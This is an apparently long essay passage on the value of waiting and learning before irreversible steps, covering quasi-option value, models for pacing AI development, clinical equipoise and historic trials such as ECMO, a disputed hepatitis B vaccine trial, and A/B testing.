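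The approach may also give up too much. Tarsney thinks a deontologist who calculates expected values has abandoned most of what made the theory distinctive. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's version keeps the absolutist's central claim, that no amount of good can justify knowingly killing an innocent person, but gives up the idea that the prohibition should have the same force when the killing is only likely. With these figures, the marksman must not accept an 11% risk of killing an innocent person, even to save a million people, but she may accept a 9% risk to save enough people.

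## The case for waiting before an irreversible step

A demolition can be postponed but not undone, so a foreman who expects to know more by next week has a reason to wait, even if demolishing now looks better than never demolishing at all. Economists developed this argument for decisions about forests, valleys and wetlands. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in a separate paper Claude Henry, showed that when a step is irreversible and more information is expected, a simple cost-benefit calculation omits quasi-option value, which is the value of what people will learn if they postpone the step. Henry used the term "irreversibility effect" for the result that the prospect of learning can justify holding back now.

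### A wetland in two periods

Suppose a government can drain a wetland for farming now, drain it later, or leave it alone. Draining is permanent. The farmland would yield 5 in the first period and 8 in the second. The wetland yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it is worth 20 if it turns out to protect a town from floods and 0 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

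Draining the wetland now is worth 13 and preserving it for good is worth 10 on average, so a simple cost-benefit comparison favours draining. But the government has a better plan if it will know the wetland's value before the second period.

| Plan | If the wetland is worth 20 | If the wetland is worth 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 0 | 10 |
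| Preserve now, drain later regardless | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Preserve now, learn, then choose | 20 | 8 | 14 |

If no news were coming, a government that had preserved the wetland would do best to keep preserving it, with an expected payoff of 10. With news, the expected payoff is 14, so the quasi-option value is 4. This is the ordinary value of information for someone who has already decided to wait.

A government indifferent to risk would still prefer to wait, since the table compares only expected values. By waiting, it gives up the first-period yield of 5 in return for an average gain of 6, because half the time it gets a wetland worth 20 instead of farmland worth 8.

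The argument depends on the step being hard to reverse. If the government could restore the wetland for free, it should drain now, take the 5, and restore the wetland if it proved valuable, for an expected 19. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that irreversibility is a matter of degree. A cleared forest, for example, may grow back with different ecological features. Draining the wetland now remains the better choice as long as restoration costs less than 10, because the government has only a 50% chance of having to pay for it and gets the extra 5 for certain.

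The news must also be right more than 90% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. If it is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 12, and the government should drain now. According to the OECD chapter, there is nothing to gain by waiting if no news is coming.

### When learning is valuable but waiting is not

If the first-period farm yield rises from 5 to 7, draining now is worth 15 and waiting is still worth 14, so the government should drain. But quasi-option value is still 4, because it is the difference between the value of waiting with news and the value of waiting without news, and neither depends on the first-period yield from draining.

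Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, credits the concept of quasi-option value to Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Michael Hanemann, and explains that it measures the value of learning conditional on preservation. A positive quasi-option value therefore shows that the cost-benefit sum undervalues waiting, but not that waiting is best.

Under Traeger's rule, waiting is better than acting now exactly when quasi-option value plus "simple option value" exceeds the net present value of acting now. That net present value is how much better acting now is than never acting. Simple option value is the gain from being free to act later even if one learns nothing in the meantime. It is zero for the wetland, since a government that had learned nothing would leave the wetland alone in the second period too.

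Simple option value matters more for investments. In one of Traeger's examples, an investor can pay 1 for a project that will turn out to be worth 4 or nothing, with even odds, so investing now has a net present value of 1. The investor can instead wait a year and learn which it is, but the delay reduces the value of everything by a tenth. Waiting is worth 1.35, so the investor should wait. Simple option value, which comes from being able to make the same investment next year without any news, accounts for 0.9 of this. Quasi-option value accounts for the other 0.45, which would be too small on its own to justify waiting.

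Finance has a related concept, often called real option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in a 1994 book. It measures the net gain from being able to postpone the decision and learn, compared with having to decide now or never. For the original wetland, this is 14 − 13 = 1.

| | First-period yield of 5 | First-period yield of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of draining now | 13 | 15 |
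| Value of waiting and learning | 14 | 14 |
| Net present value of draining now | 3 | 5 |
| Quasi-option value | 4 | 4 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 1 | 0 |
| Best choice | wait | drain now |

The Dixit-Pindyck value is the most the government should pay for permission to put off the decision. It is easier to use than quasi-option value, because a positive value means waiting is best. The two are easy to confuse. The OECD chapter's final formula for quasi-option value gives 1 for the wetland, not 4.

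There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. It also reports a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents valued a year's delay to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

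### Harm from waiting, and learning by acting

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but also can't restore an ice sheet that melts while they study the problem. Irreversibility alone could therefore support either spending later or cutting emissions sooner.

Such harm counts against waiting, like the danger to passers-by when the foreman's crew runs late. With a first-period yield of 5, waiting beats draining by only 1, so the government should drain now if the expected harm from delay, for instance through hunger, is greater than 1. Counting the harm this way answers the objection in principle, but it means that "don't do anything you can't undo" is not a safe rule when doing nothing also has permanent effects.

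Some things can be learned only by acting. Suppose the government can't find out what the wetland does for the town without draining part of it. It could drain a tenth and watch what happens. If values are proportional to area and the small plot is as informative as the whole, the drained tenth is worth 1.3 and the remaining nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. The total of 13.9 is more than the 13 from draining everything and almost as much as the 14 from free information. A trial works well when a small step reveals what a large one would do, but poorly when the harm appears only at full scale, as it might if the town stayed dry until the last tenth was drained.

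Expecting to learn can even justify taking more risk now. Suppose the wetland might be worth 30 instead of 20, and the government can restore it for 8. Without news, the best plan is to preserve it, which is worth 15. With news, preserving first is worth 19, but draining first is worth 20, because the government takes the 5, learns, and restores the wetland only if that is worthwhile. The prospect of news therefore changes the best first step from preserving to draining. The irreversibility effect depends on how much of the damage people could repair after learning about it.

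### Slow adoption of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument to technologies such as generative AI. They imagine a planner who cares only about expected value and decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner slightly more confident that none is coming.

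In their numerical example, the planner starts with a credence of 0.2 that there will be a disaster, and expects it to take 20 years on average if it comes. After 20 quiet years, that credence would fall to about 0.08. Half the sectors using the new technology when disaster strikes are stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the planner should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years.

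Surprisingly, the model implies that a technology should spread more slowly if it improves faster. One reason is that damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. The other is that most of the benefits then lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with output.

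These figures depend heavily on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, but less so for chatbots in secondary schools, one of their own examples of an irreversible use. It is hard to see how anyone would learn that chatbots harm pupils' learning if hardly any pupils used them. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may teach people something and might justify experiments in a few sectors. They also warn that the right values for the model's parameters are hugely uncertain.

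Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because the firm cannot scale back down, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes as news comes in. The regulator need not penalize a firm for going slower than the cap, because a firm that takes risks more readily than society would like holds back only for good reason, and its caution then benefits everyone else too.

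Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. Losing that learning is a real drawback of pausing. The absence of harm is weaker evidence against the letter, because a decision to wait can be right even if the danger never appears, just as it can be right to search a building that turns out to be empty.

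### What delay costs if AI could save lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the harm done by delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI that far surpassed humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

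Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years with it. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, the same kind of comparison that gave the wrong answer for the wetland. When Bostrom allows for delay, waiting is often best because safety work lowers the risk. The longest delays are best when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it improves very slowly, a long wait lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die during it.

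Bostrom also gives a reason to hurry at first and leave time to learn later. Safety researchers can study only predecessors of the most capable systems until those systems exist. They can then test the real system directly, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress over the following weeks and months. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause before deploying the system widely. This works only if someone can enforce the pause and if merely having the system is not already too dangerous. Bostrom also notes that a pause could backfire, for example by coming too early and making people less willing to accept another, or by shifting the work to less scrupulous developers.

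His results also count only people already alive. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives weight to them has a reason to accept much longer delays. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from that perspective if they lowered the risk of extinction.

### Delay that brings news and delay that does not

Waiting can reveal how dangerous something is and give people time to make it less dangerous. A government that puts off draining a wetland may learn whether the town needs it for flood protection, or may build a levee so that the town needs the wetland less. The levee makes waiting worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, so its benefit is not quasi-option value, which comes from learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo draw this distinction for AI, and so does Bostrom.

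Bostrom's model of safety tests shows how testing can inform a launch decision even if it doesn't make the system safer. The true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. If nobody improved the system, a single pass would lower that average to about 20%, and a single fail would raise it to about 80%. The best plan in this model is to launch early if the tests go well and late if they go badly, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends crucially on whether decision-makers will respond to them.

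In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies delay that brings protection, and separates the danger of advancing to a more capable model from the danger of operating existing models. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second. If existing models carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause would expose people to a risk of about 11%. Unless the pause produced enough knowledge or protection to offset that risk, it would leave them worse off.

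Gan's results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which is unknown. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. To keep the monthly risk below a set ceiling, safety research must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes around 17 months in total. To stay ahead of rivals, the company must complete this research and develop the models within at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

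Learning how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable. A policy designed for productivity near the lowest workable level costs customers 13% of the value of five years' AI services. If the regulator could be sure that productivity matched the scenario, it could choose a policy that costs them 4.1%. These figures are illustrations based on forecasters' judgments, since nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

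### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put off one of these steps. Its chief executive, Amodei, says the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how well it pursues its developers' intended goals) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it enough to steer it safely.

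By that description, the delay was mainly for protection, not information. The security work also affects whether the step is reversible, because a company can delete a model it has trained but cannot get back stolen weights. If better security prevents a theft, Anthropic can still change its mind about the model after training it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't measure how well prepared anyone would be when those capabilities arrive, and six weeks of security work could be very valuable even if it didn't postpone them at all. But two or three extra days are worth very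 little as time for governments and the public to learn more before the capabilities arrive.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock calculate from the AI Futures Project's model, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

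Lifland thinks even that would be too short, because he doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei worries that authoritarian states would build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. They disagree partly about how long the necessary research will take and partly about what rivals would do in the meantime.

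Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. Slowing down would be enough if the driver could then see the edge in time to brake. Similarly, slowing AI development is enough only if warning signs appear before the irreversible step and companies are able to stop when they see them.

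At present they may not be able to. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, argues that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Such tools could be worth paying for even if nobody ever used them. Suppose the government with the wetland did not yet know whether the first-period yield would be 5 or 7, and thought each equally likely. It should pay up to 0.5 for the right to postpone its decision, even though half the time it would drain the wetland at once.

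## When people may be exposed to risk so that others can learn

To find out whether a new drug works, doctors have to give it to some patients, give others the standard treatment, and compare the results. The most reliable way to do this is a randomized trial, which assigns patients to treatments at random so that other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the outcome.

A doctor who runs such a trial owes her current patients the best available treatment, but she also needs to find out which treatment is best so that future patients can receive it. These aims conflict if she already thinks the new drug is better, because randomizing then means giving some of her current patients the treatment she believes is worse.

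In 1974, the law professor Charles Fried proposed a condition for such trials. *Rehabilitating Equipoise* (Miller and Weijer, 2003) summarizes it as requiring that a doctor offer a patient a place in a trial only if the doctor is genuinely uncertain which treatment is preferable. Fried called this uncertainty equipoise. If a doctor judges the treatments to be exactly equal, assigning one at random leaves the patient no worse off in expectation.

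### How one result upsets individual equipoise

Individual equipoise rarely lasts. Suppose one of two treatments, A and B, saves 60% of patients and the other saves 50%, and a doctor has a credence of 0.5 that B is better. She gives A to one patient, who dies, and B to another, who lives. Conditionalizing on these results raises her credence that B is better to 0.6. On her credences, the next patient now has a 56% chance of surviving with B and a 54% chance with A. The difference is small, but she is no longer indifferent, so Fried's requirement means she must stop after two patients.

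Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, observes that people usually worry about doctors losing equipoise near the end of a trial, when the results are just short of statistical significance. But the first pair of patients contributes as much to the final statistics as the last, so a doctor who objects to recruiting patients near the end should also object after the first pair. Many doctors lose equipoise before the trial starts, because the evidence that makes a new treatment worth testing also makes it look better. Freedman cites a breast cancer trial that failed to recruit enough patients, largely because its doctors already had a preference.

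One proposal for preserving equipoise is to let only an independent committee see the results as they come in, so that the doctors don't know them. Freedman replies that doctors have a duty to discover information that bears on treatment as well as to use what they know. A doctor who agrees not to see the early results is like one who doesn't phone the laboratory for a patient's test results. The duty to inform oneself applies here too, and it makes deliberate ignorance a poor way to preserve equipoise.

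Others would weaken the duty to the patient. The statistician Paul Meier suggested that most people would give up a modest expected gain so that something valuable could be learned, and the philosopher Don Marquis wondered whether research needed an ethics that justified conscripting patients. Freedman doubts that enough very ill people would volunteer for treatment they knew was worse, and adds that conscription would not justify anything.

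### Honest disagreement among experts

Freedman's solution is to consider the expert community's uncertainty rather than the individual doctor's. He calls this uncertainty clinical equipoise. It exists when competent specialists honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or would disagree once they heard of the new one. A trial must begin in this state, and researchers must design it so that, if completed successfully, it can be expected to resolve the disagreement.

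The doctors running the trial may therefore have a strong preference. Freedman imagines them telling an ethics committee that they would want treatment B for their own families. He thinks the trial is still ethical, provided they recognize that responsible colleagues favour A. Which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of luck, and an equally competent one might have recommended A. If the doctors' preference rests on more than a hunch, they may have to disclose it, and patients can refuse to take part.

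Clinical equipoise lasts until the evidence is so strong that no open-minded specialist who knew of it would still choose the treatment that did worse. Requiring equipoise also rules out trials of quack remedies that no expert supports, however strong the political pressure to run them.

Freedman argues that medical ethics gives no weight to a doctor's preference for a treatment unless it rests on public evidence that would convince the profession. This is persuasive when the preference is a hunch, but less so when the doctor has good evidence that her colleagues are slow to accept. Their disagreement is a reason for her to be less confident, but it need not bring her credence back to 0.5. If it remains at 0.6, she still expects a patient who gets A to lose two percentage points in their chance of survival.

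Miller and Weijer argue that Fried's requirement and Freedman's are each incomplete without the other. Fried's protects the doctor's duty to her patient, while Freedman's is for the boards that review research to use in deciding which trials society should approve. They seem right to separate these two questions, but this means that a board's approval doesn't settle whether a particular doctor may enrol a particular patient.

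### The argument that research is not treatment

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject both versions. In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), they argue that equipoise wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research. A doctor must judge what is best for each patient. No good doctor would choose a drug by tossing a coin, or give it without knowing what it was, yet both are normal in a trial. If a doctor's ordinary duties governed trials, these methods would be wrong even when the treatments were equally good.

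Miller and Brody also separate two principles that clinical equipoise combines: a trial should address a question whose answer nobody yet knows, and no participant should get treatment known to be inferior. Suppose researchers compare a new antidepressant with a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The trial satisfies the first principle because nobody knows whether the drug will do better, but it violates the second because effective antidepressants already exist. Miller and Brody think such a trial can still be justified, partly because a comparison between two active drugs can be hard to interpret. Symptoms of depression come and go, so if both groups improve equally, both drugs may have worked or neither may have.

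The best example from critics of equipoise compares a placebo trial in depression with a brain-imaging study of the biology of depression. Both leave people untreated for six weeks and risk making their symptoms worse. Defenders of equipoise apply it only to treatments, so they would forbid the trial but might allow the imaging study if the knowledge was worth the risk. It is hard to see why the same risk to the same kind of person should be judged by two different standards. Blood draws, biopsies and studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers raise the same difficulty, since none of them would be good treatment for the people who undergo them.

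Miller and Brody would replace equipoise with a standard of non-exploitation. The aim of research is utilitarian, since benefits to many future patients are supposed to justify exposing a few people to risk now. But researchers must pursue that aim within limits that protect participants, such as informed consent, fair selection and a ceiling on risk that applies however valuable the study is. A worthless or badly designed study can't justify even a small risk.

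This explains the placebo trial and the infection studies better, but Miller and Brody concede that their account of exploitation is thin. A review board applying equipoise asks whether any arm of the trial is worse than available care, while a board applying non-exploitation must judge whether a risk is excessive, all things considered, without a method for doing so. That may explain why people still treat equipoise as the standard for randomized trials although its faults are well known, as *Clinical equipoise* (2024), a review of the debate, reports.

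### Deciding for a patient and deciding for everyone

The philosopher Fred Gifford raises a different objection to clinical equipoise. According to *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023), he argues that a doctor choosing for one patient needs less evidence than an official deciding whether to approve a drug, so equipoise among doctors will disappear before the trial produces the evidence officials need.

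Freedman's term also combines changes that need separate arguments. One replaces a single doctor's opinion with the community's. Another replaces a narrow scientific question, such as which drug shrinks tumours more, with the practical question of which is better for patients overall. Asking the practical question makes trials more useful, but it doesn't make equipoise last longer, because a doctor can lose her uncertainty about it just as fast. Relying on the community's opinion helps only if experts disagree. If they all interpreted evidence in the same way and began undecided, the first pair of results would persuade all of them at once. It is also unclear how many dissenters are needed to maintain equipoise. If one is enough, a stubborn specialist could prolong a trial for years, but if half the profession is needed, most trials would have to stop early.

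A defender can answer part of this by applying clinical equipoise to each patient separately. Suppose two competent specialists fully examine a woman, and one recommends A for her while the other recommends B. A trial that randomly assigns her to A or B will give her a treatment that a good doctor would have recommended, and forbidding her to enter it would be paternalistic. If she had a heart condition that A would aggravate, no specialist would recommend A, and she should stay out of the trial even though experts disagreed about most other patients. Gelfand (2019), in *A partial defense of clinical equipoise*, likewise thinks a slightly modified version of Freedman's requirement is justified.

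Considering patients one at a time explains who may enter a trial but doesn't close the gap that Gifford identified. London and colleagues reply that there is no principled reason for doctors and officials to need different amounts of evidence, but there is one under the expected-value rule. In the earlier example of treatments that save 60% and 50%, suppose that giving each to 500 more patients would settle which is better. Without those results, doctors would give everyone B.

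| Credence that B is better | Future patients | Expected lives lost by giving 500 people A | Expected lives saved later | Expected-value rule | Clinical equipoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, experts divided | 100 | 10 | 4 | stop | continue |
| 0.6, experts divided | 10,000 | 10 | 400 | continue | continue |
| 0.95, experts agree on B | 1,000 | 45 | 5 | stop | stop |
| 0.95, experts agree on B | 100,000 | 45 | 500 | continue | stop |

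Fried's requirement would stop the trial in all four cases. In the last row, every doctor should give her own patient B, yet there is a 5% chance that 100,000 people will get the worse treatment. Under the expected-value rule, the trial should continue, even though 500 people would get a treatment that no expert would choose for them. Clinical equipoise forbids this, whatever the number of future patients.

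The first row shows the opposite disagreement. If only 100 people will get the disease after the trial, the trial is expected to cause more deaths than it can prevent. Clinical equipoise permits it anyway, because Freedman's conditions concern whether the results would persuade experts, not how many people would benefit.

London and colleagues point out that officials can often resolve their remaining doubts with observational studies, natural experiments or animal research instead of randomizing more patients, which makes the conflict in the last row less severe. Officials then choose between another trial, which is more reliable but exposes more patients to risk, and a less reliable source that exposes fewer. The expected-value rule may favour the less reliable source.

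### When a trial would settle something

On Freedman's view, disagreement among experts makes a trial permissible, but the trial may still be uninformative. London and colleagues imagine plotting each expert's confidence that A is better on a scale from 0 to 100%. For a trial to be fair to its participants, at least a reasonable minority of experts must be on each side of 50%. Whether the trial is also worth running depends on how the experts' confidence is distributed along the scale.

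Almost everyone may be close to 50% because good evidence shows that the treatments are equally effective, in which case there is little left to learn. Or they may be close to 50% because hardly anyone knows anything yet, in which case researchers could learn a lot from laboratory work or small early studies at less risk to patients. The foreman's indifference about demolishing made information valuable to him, but being indifferent between two treatments because they are known to be equivalent doesn't make further information valuable.

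If expert opinions are spread evenly across the whole scale, the experts probably disagree about basic theory, and one trial may not change their minds. If they have split into two camps, a trial can be very valuable, but its results may come too late. In 1970 a well-run trial found that tolbutamide, a widely used diabetes drug, was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors refused to believe it. London and colleagues suggest that a trial held earlier, when the drug had only a few committed supporters, might have prevented a long controversy.

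They think the best time for a large trial is when most experts mildly prefer the standard treatment and a small group strongly favours the new one. Opinion was probably divided this way before the melanoma drug vemurafenib was developed. The standard drug did little for survival and had heavy side effects, while a few specialists expected the new approach to be far better. A good trial at this stage can win over the majority or discourage the enthusiasts before doctors become entrenched in their views.

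This brings clinical equipoise closer to the value of information, since both now depend on whether a result would change what people do. London and colleagues don't say how large a minority has to be to count as reasonable, or whether a few experts' strong confidence should outweigh many experts' mild doubts.

### The ECMO trials

In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine takes over from a newborn's failing lungs by drawing blood from the baby, adding oxygen and pumping it back. The procedure is invasive and can cause dangerous bleeding. By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan had used it to save babies they had expected to die, and they didn't want to assign half the babies in a trial to conventional care.

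Their trial, published in 1985, shifted the odds towards whichever treatment was succeeding, much as bandit algorithms do. The researchers assigned each baby a treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. When a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and when one died, they added a ball for the other.

The first baby drew ECMO and lived, and the second drew conventional care and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional care, and each later success with ECMO made it more likely to be drawn again. The next ten babies all drew ECMO and lived. Given those successes, the chance of drawing ECMO ten times in a row was 3/13, or about 23%.

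The Michigan team saw this as confirmation, but many other doctors did not, because only one baby had received conventional care. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the twelve babies was going to die, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one in conventional care.

A team in Boston, led by Pearl O'Rourke, therefore ran a second trial, published in 1989. They gave babies equal odds of either treatment until four had died in one group, and then gave every later baby the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional care died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. If the treatments were equally good, the chance that all four deaths would fall in the conventional group was about 5%. The researchers asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, so the other parents did not know that their children were in a trial.

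Some critics thought the Boston trial should never have begun, while others thought it was too small to settle the question. British specialists ran a third trial with 185 babies, stopped it early when ECMO proved clearly better, and published the results in 1996.

| Trial | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths on conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989, first phase | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
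| Boston, 1989, second phase | 1 of 20 | none enrolled |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The British trial convinced most of the remaining doubters, but 54 of the 92 babies on conventional care died. If they had died at the same rate as the babies on ECMO, about 30 would have died, or about 24 fewer. Not all of those extra deaths were due to the trial, though, because only a few British hospitals offered ECMO, and many of these babies would have had conventional care without a trial.

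The doubters also had a point, because the American results were a poor guide to how British babies would do. The death rate on ECMO was 32% in Britain and about 3% in Boston. By Freedman's standard, the British trial was permissible if the specialists who still favoured conventional care were reasonable to do so. Someone already convinced by the first two trials could say that 92 babies were exposed to a worse treatment because other people were slow to accept the evidence.

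The Michigan design is hard to assess under the expected-value rule because the calculation has to include the trials that came after it. The design protected most of the babies in the first trial, since only one of twelve received the treatment that was failing. But its results persuaded so few people that two more trials followed, in which 58 babies died on conventional care. Splitting the babies more evenly between treatments in 1985 would have put more of them at risk at the start. It might also have led to fewer deaths overall, but nobody knows.

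### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

Equipoise was central to a dispute in 2026 over a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*. Guinea-Bissau first vaccinates babies against hepatitis B at six weeks. The World Health Organization recommends a dose at birth, which prevents 70–95% of infections passed from mother to child. The Bandim Health Project, a research centre in the country, planned to use $1.6 million from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to enrol 14,000 newborns and give half of them the extra dose at birth.

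The researchers accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B, but wanted to know whether giving it at birth, along with two other vaccines, has wider effects on health. The Bandim Health Project's *Ethical Questions About the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* argues that clinical equipoise concerns the overall balance of benefits and risks, and that this balance is uncertain. As evidence, it cites critics who said the trial deprived babies of a vital vaccine and others who said it exposed them to a harmful one.

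That is weak evidence. Freedman's standard requires disagreement among informed experts, and contradictory public accusations don't show that experts disagree. A better argument is that earlier studies in The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau raised questions about a link between the birth dose and higher mortality. WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* found no credible safety signal strong enough to justify withholding a dose that more than 115 countries use. About 90% of newborns infected during childbirth become chronic carriers, with a high risk of liver disease. WHO also thought the design too prone to bias to be of much use. If so, the trial would expose newborns to risk and yield little information.

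The researchers' other argument doesn't depend on equipoise. The Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) points out that no baby in the trial would get less than under national policy, and half would get more. That policy did not include a birth dose until a rollout planned for 2028. WHO answers that researchers may not use scarcity to justify withholding proven care. BMJ Group's *Controversial African vaccine trial likened to Tuskegee is “cancelled”* reports that Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, made a similar criticism.

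Here the expected-value rule and clinical equipoise can conflict even if everyone accepts the same facts. If the only alternative to the trial was no birth dose for anyone, the trial would protect up to 7,000 more babies and also produce information, so the rule would favour it even if every expert thought the birth dose better. Clinical equipoise would still forbid assigning the other 7,000 to care that all the experts considered worse. But the expected-value rule requires comparing all the available options, including giving the dose to all 14,000 babies. The grant came to about $114 per baby, far more than the price of a dose. Comparing the trial only with current policy therefore makes the trial look better than it should, unless the money could be spent only on research.

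Screening mothers for the virus would have shown which babies were most at risk. The researchers at first left it out, partly because they could not guarantee treatment to the mothers who tested positive. This is a serious difficulty, but it also means they chose not to learn something partly because of what they would then owe people. The Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) later added maternal screening and a placebo, and Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the revision in July.

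The government still refused. It had halted the trial in January, and in October the health minister said the suspension remained in force. By November the trial had been cancelled and police had seized a batch of vaccines, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a republished BBC report. If officials introduce the birth dose in early 2027, as they are considering, newborns will get it sooner, but researchers there will lose the chance to compare babies who receive it with babies who would have gone without it anyway.

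## Experimenting on users with A/B tests and bandit algorithms

Companies that run websites and apps experiment on far more people than medical researchers do, usually without telling their users. Their standard method is the A/B test, which randomly gives some users version A of a product and others version B, then compares the results. An online shop might test two checkout pages, or a social network might test two ways of ranking posts.

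Defenders of A/B tests point out that a company also puts its users at risk when it launches an untested change, since it exposes all of them instead of half and has nothing to compare the results with. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pearson, an educational publisher that drew public criticism for randomly giving schools different versions of its maths and computer science software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have followed its instincts and given every student the messages, probably without complaint from anyone. In a lecture of the same title, Meyer (2019) argues that health systems, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

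### What a test costs

Suppose a company has 10,000 users and no idea which of two versions is better. Version A succeeds with 50% of users and version B with 60%, where a success might be a student finishing a lesson.

| Plan | Expected successes | Successes lost compared with B for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 6,000 | 0 |
| Half get A, half get B | 5,500 | 500 |
| Toss a coin and give everyone the same version | 5,500 (either 5,000 or 6,000) | 500 (either 1,000 or 0) |

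The even split loses 500 successes, the same as the coin toss does on average, so an undecided company can expect to lose nothing extra by running the test. It also learns which version is better, whereas a coin toss would show it only how well one of them does. If another 100,000 users arrive later, a company that ran the test can give them all B and lose no more successes. A company that tossed a coin and kept the result will lose an average of 5,500 successes in total.

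The case for testing is weaker if the company already has good evidence. With a well-founded credence of 0.8 that B is better, launching B at once loses only 200 successes on average among the first 10,000 users. Splitting those users evenly is then worthwhile only if more than 15,000 others will follow.

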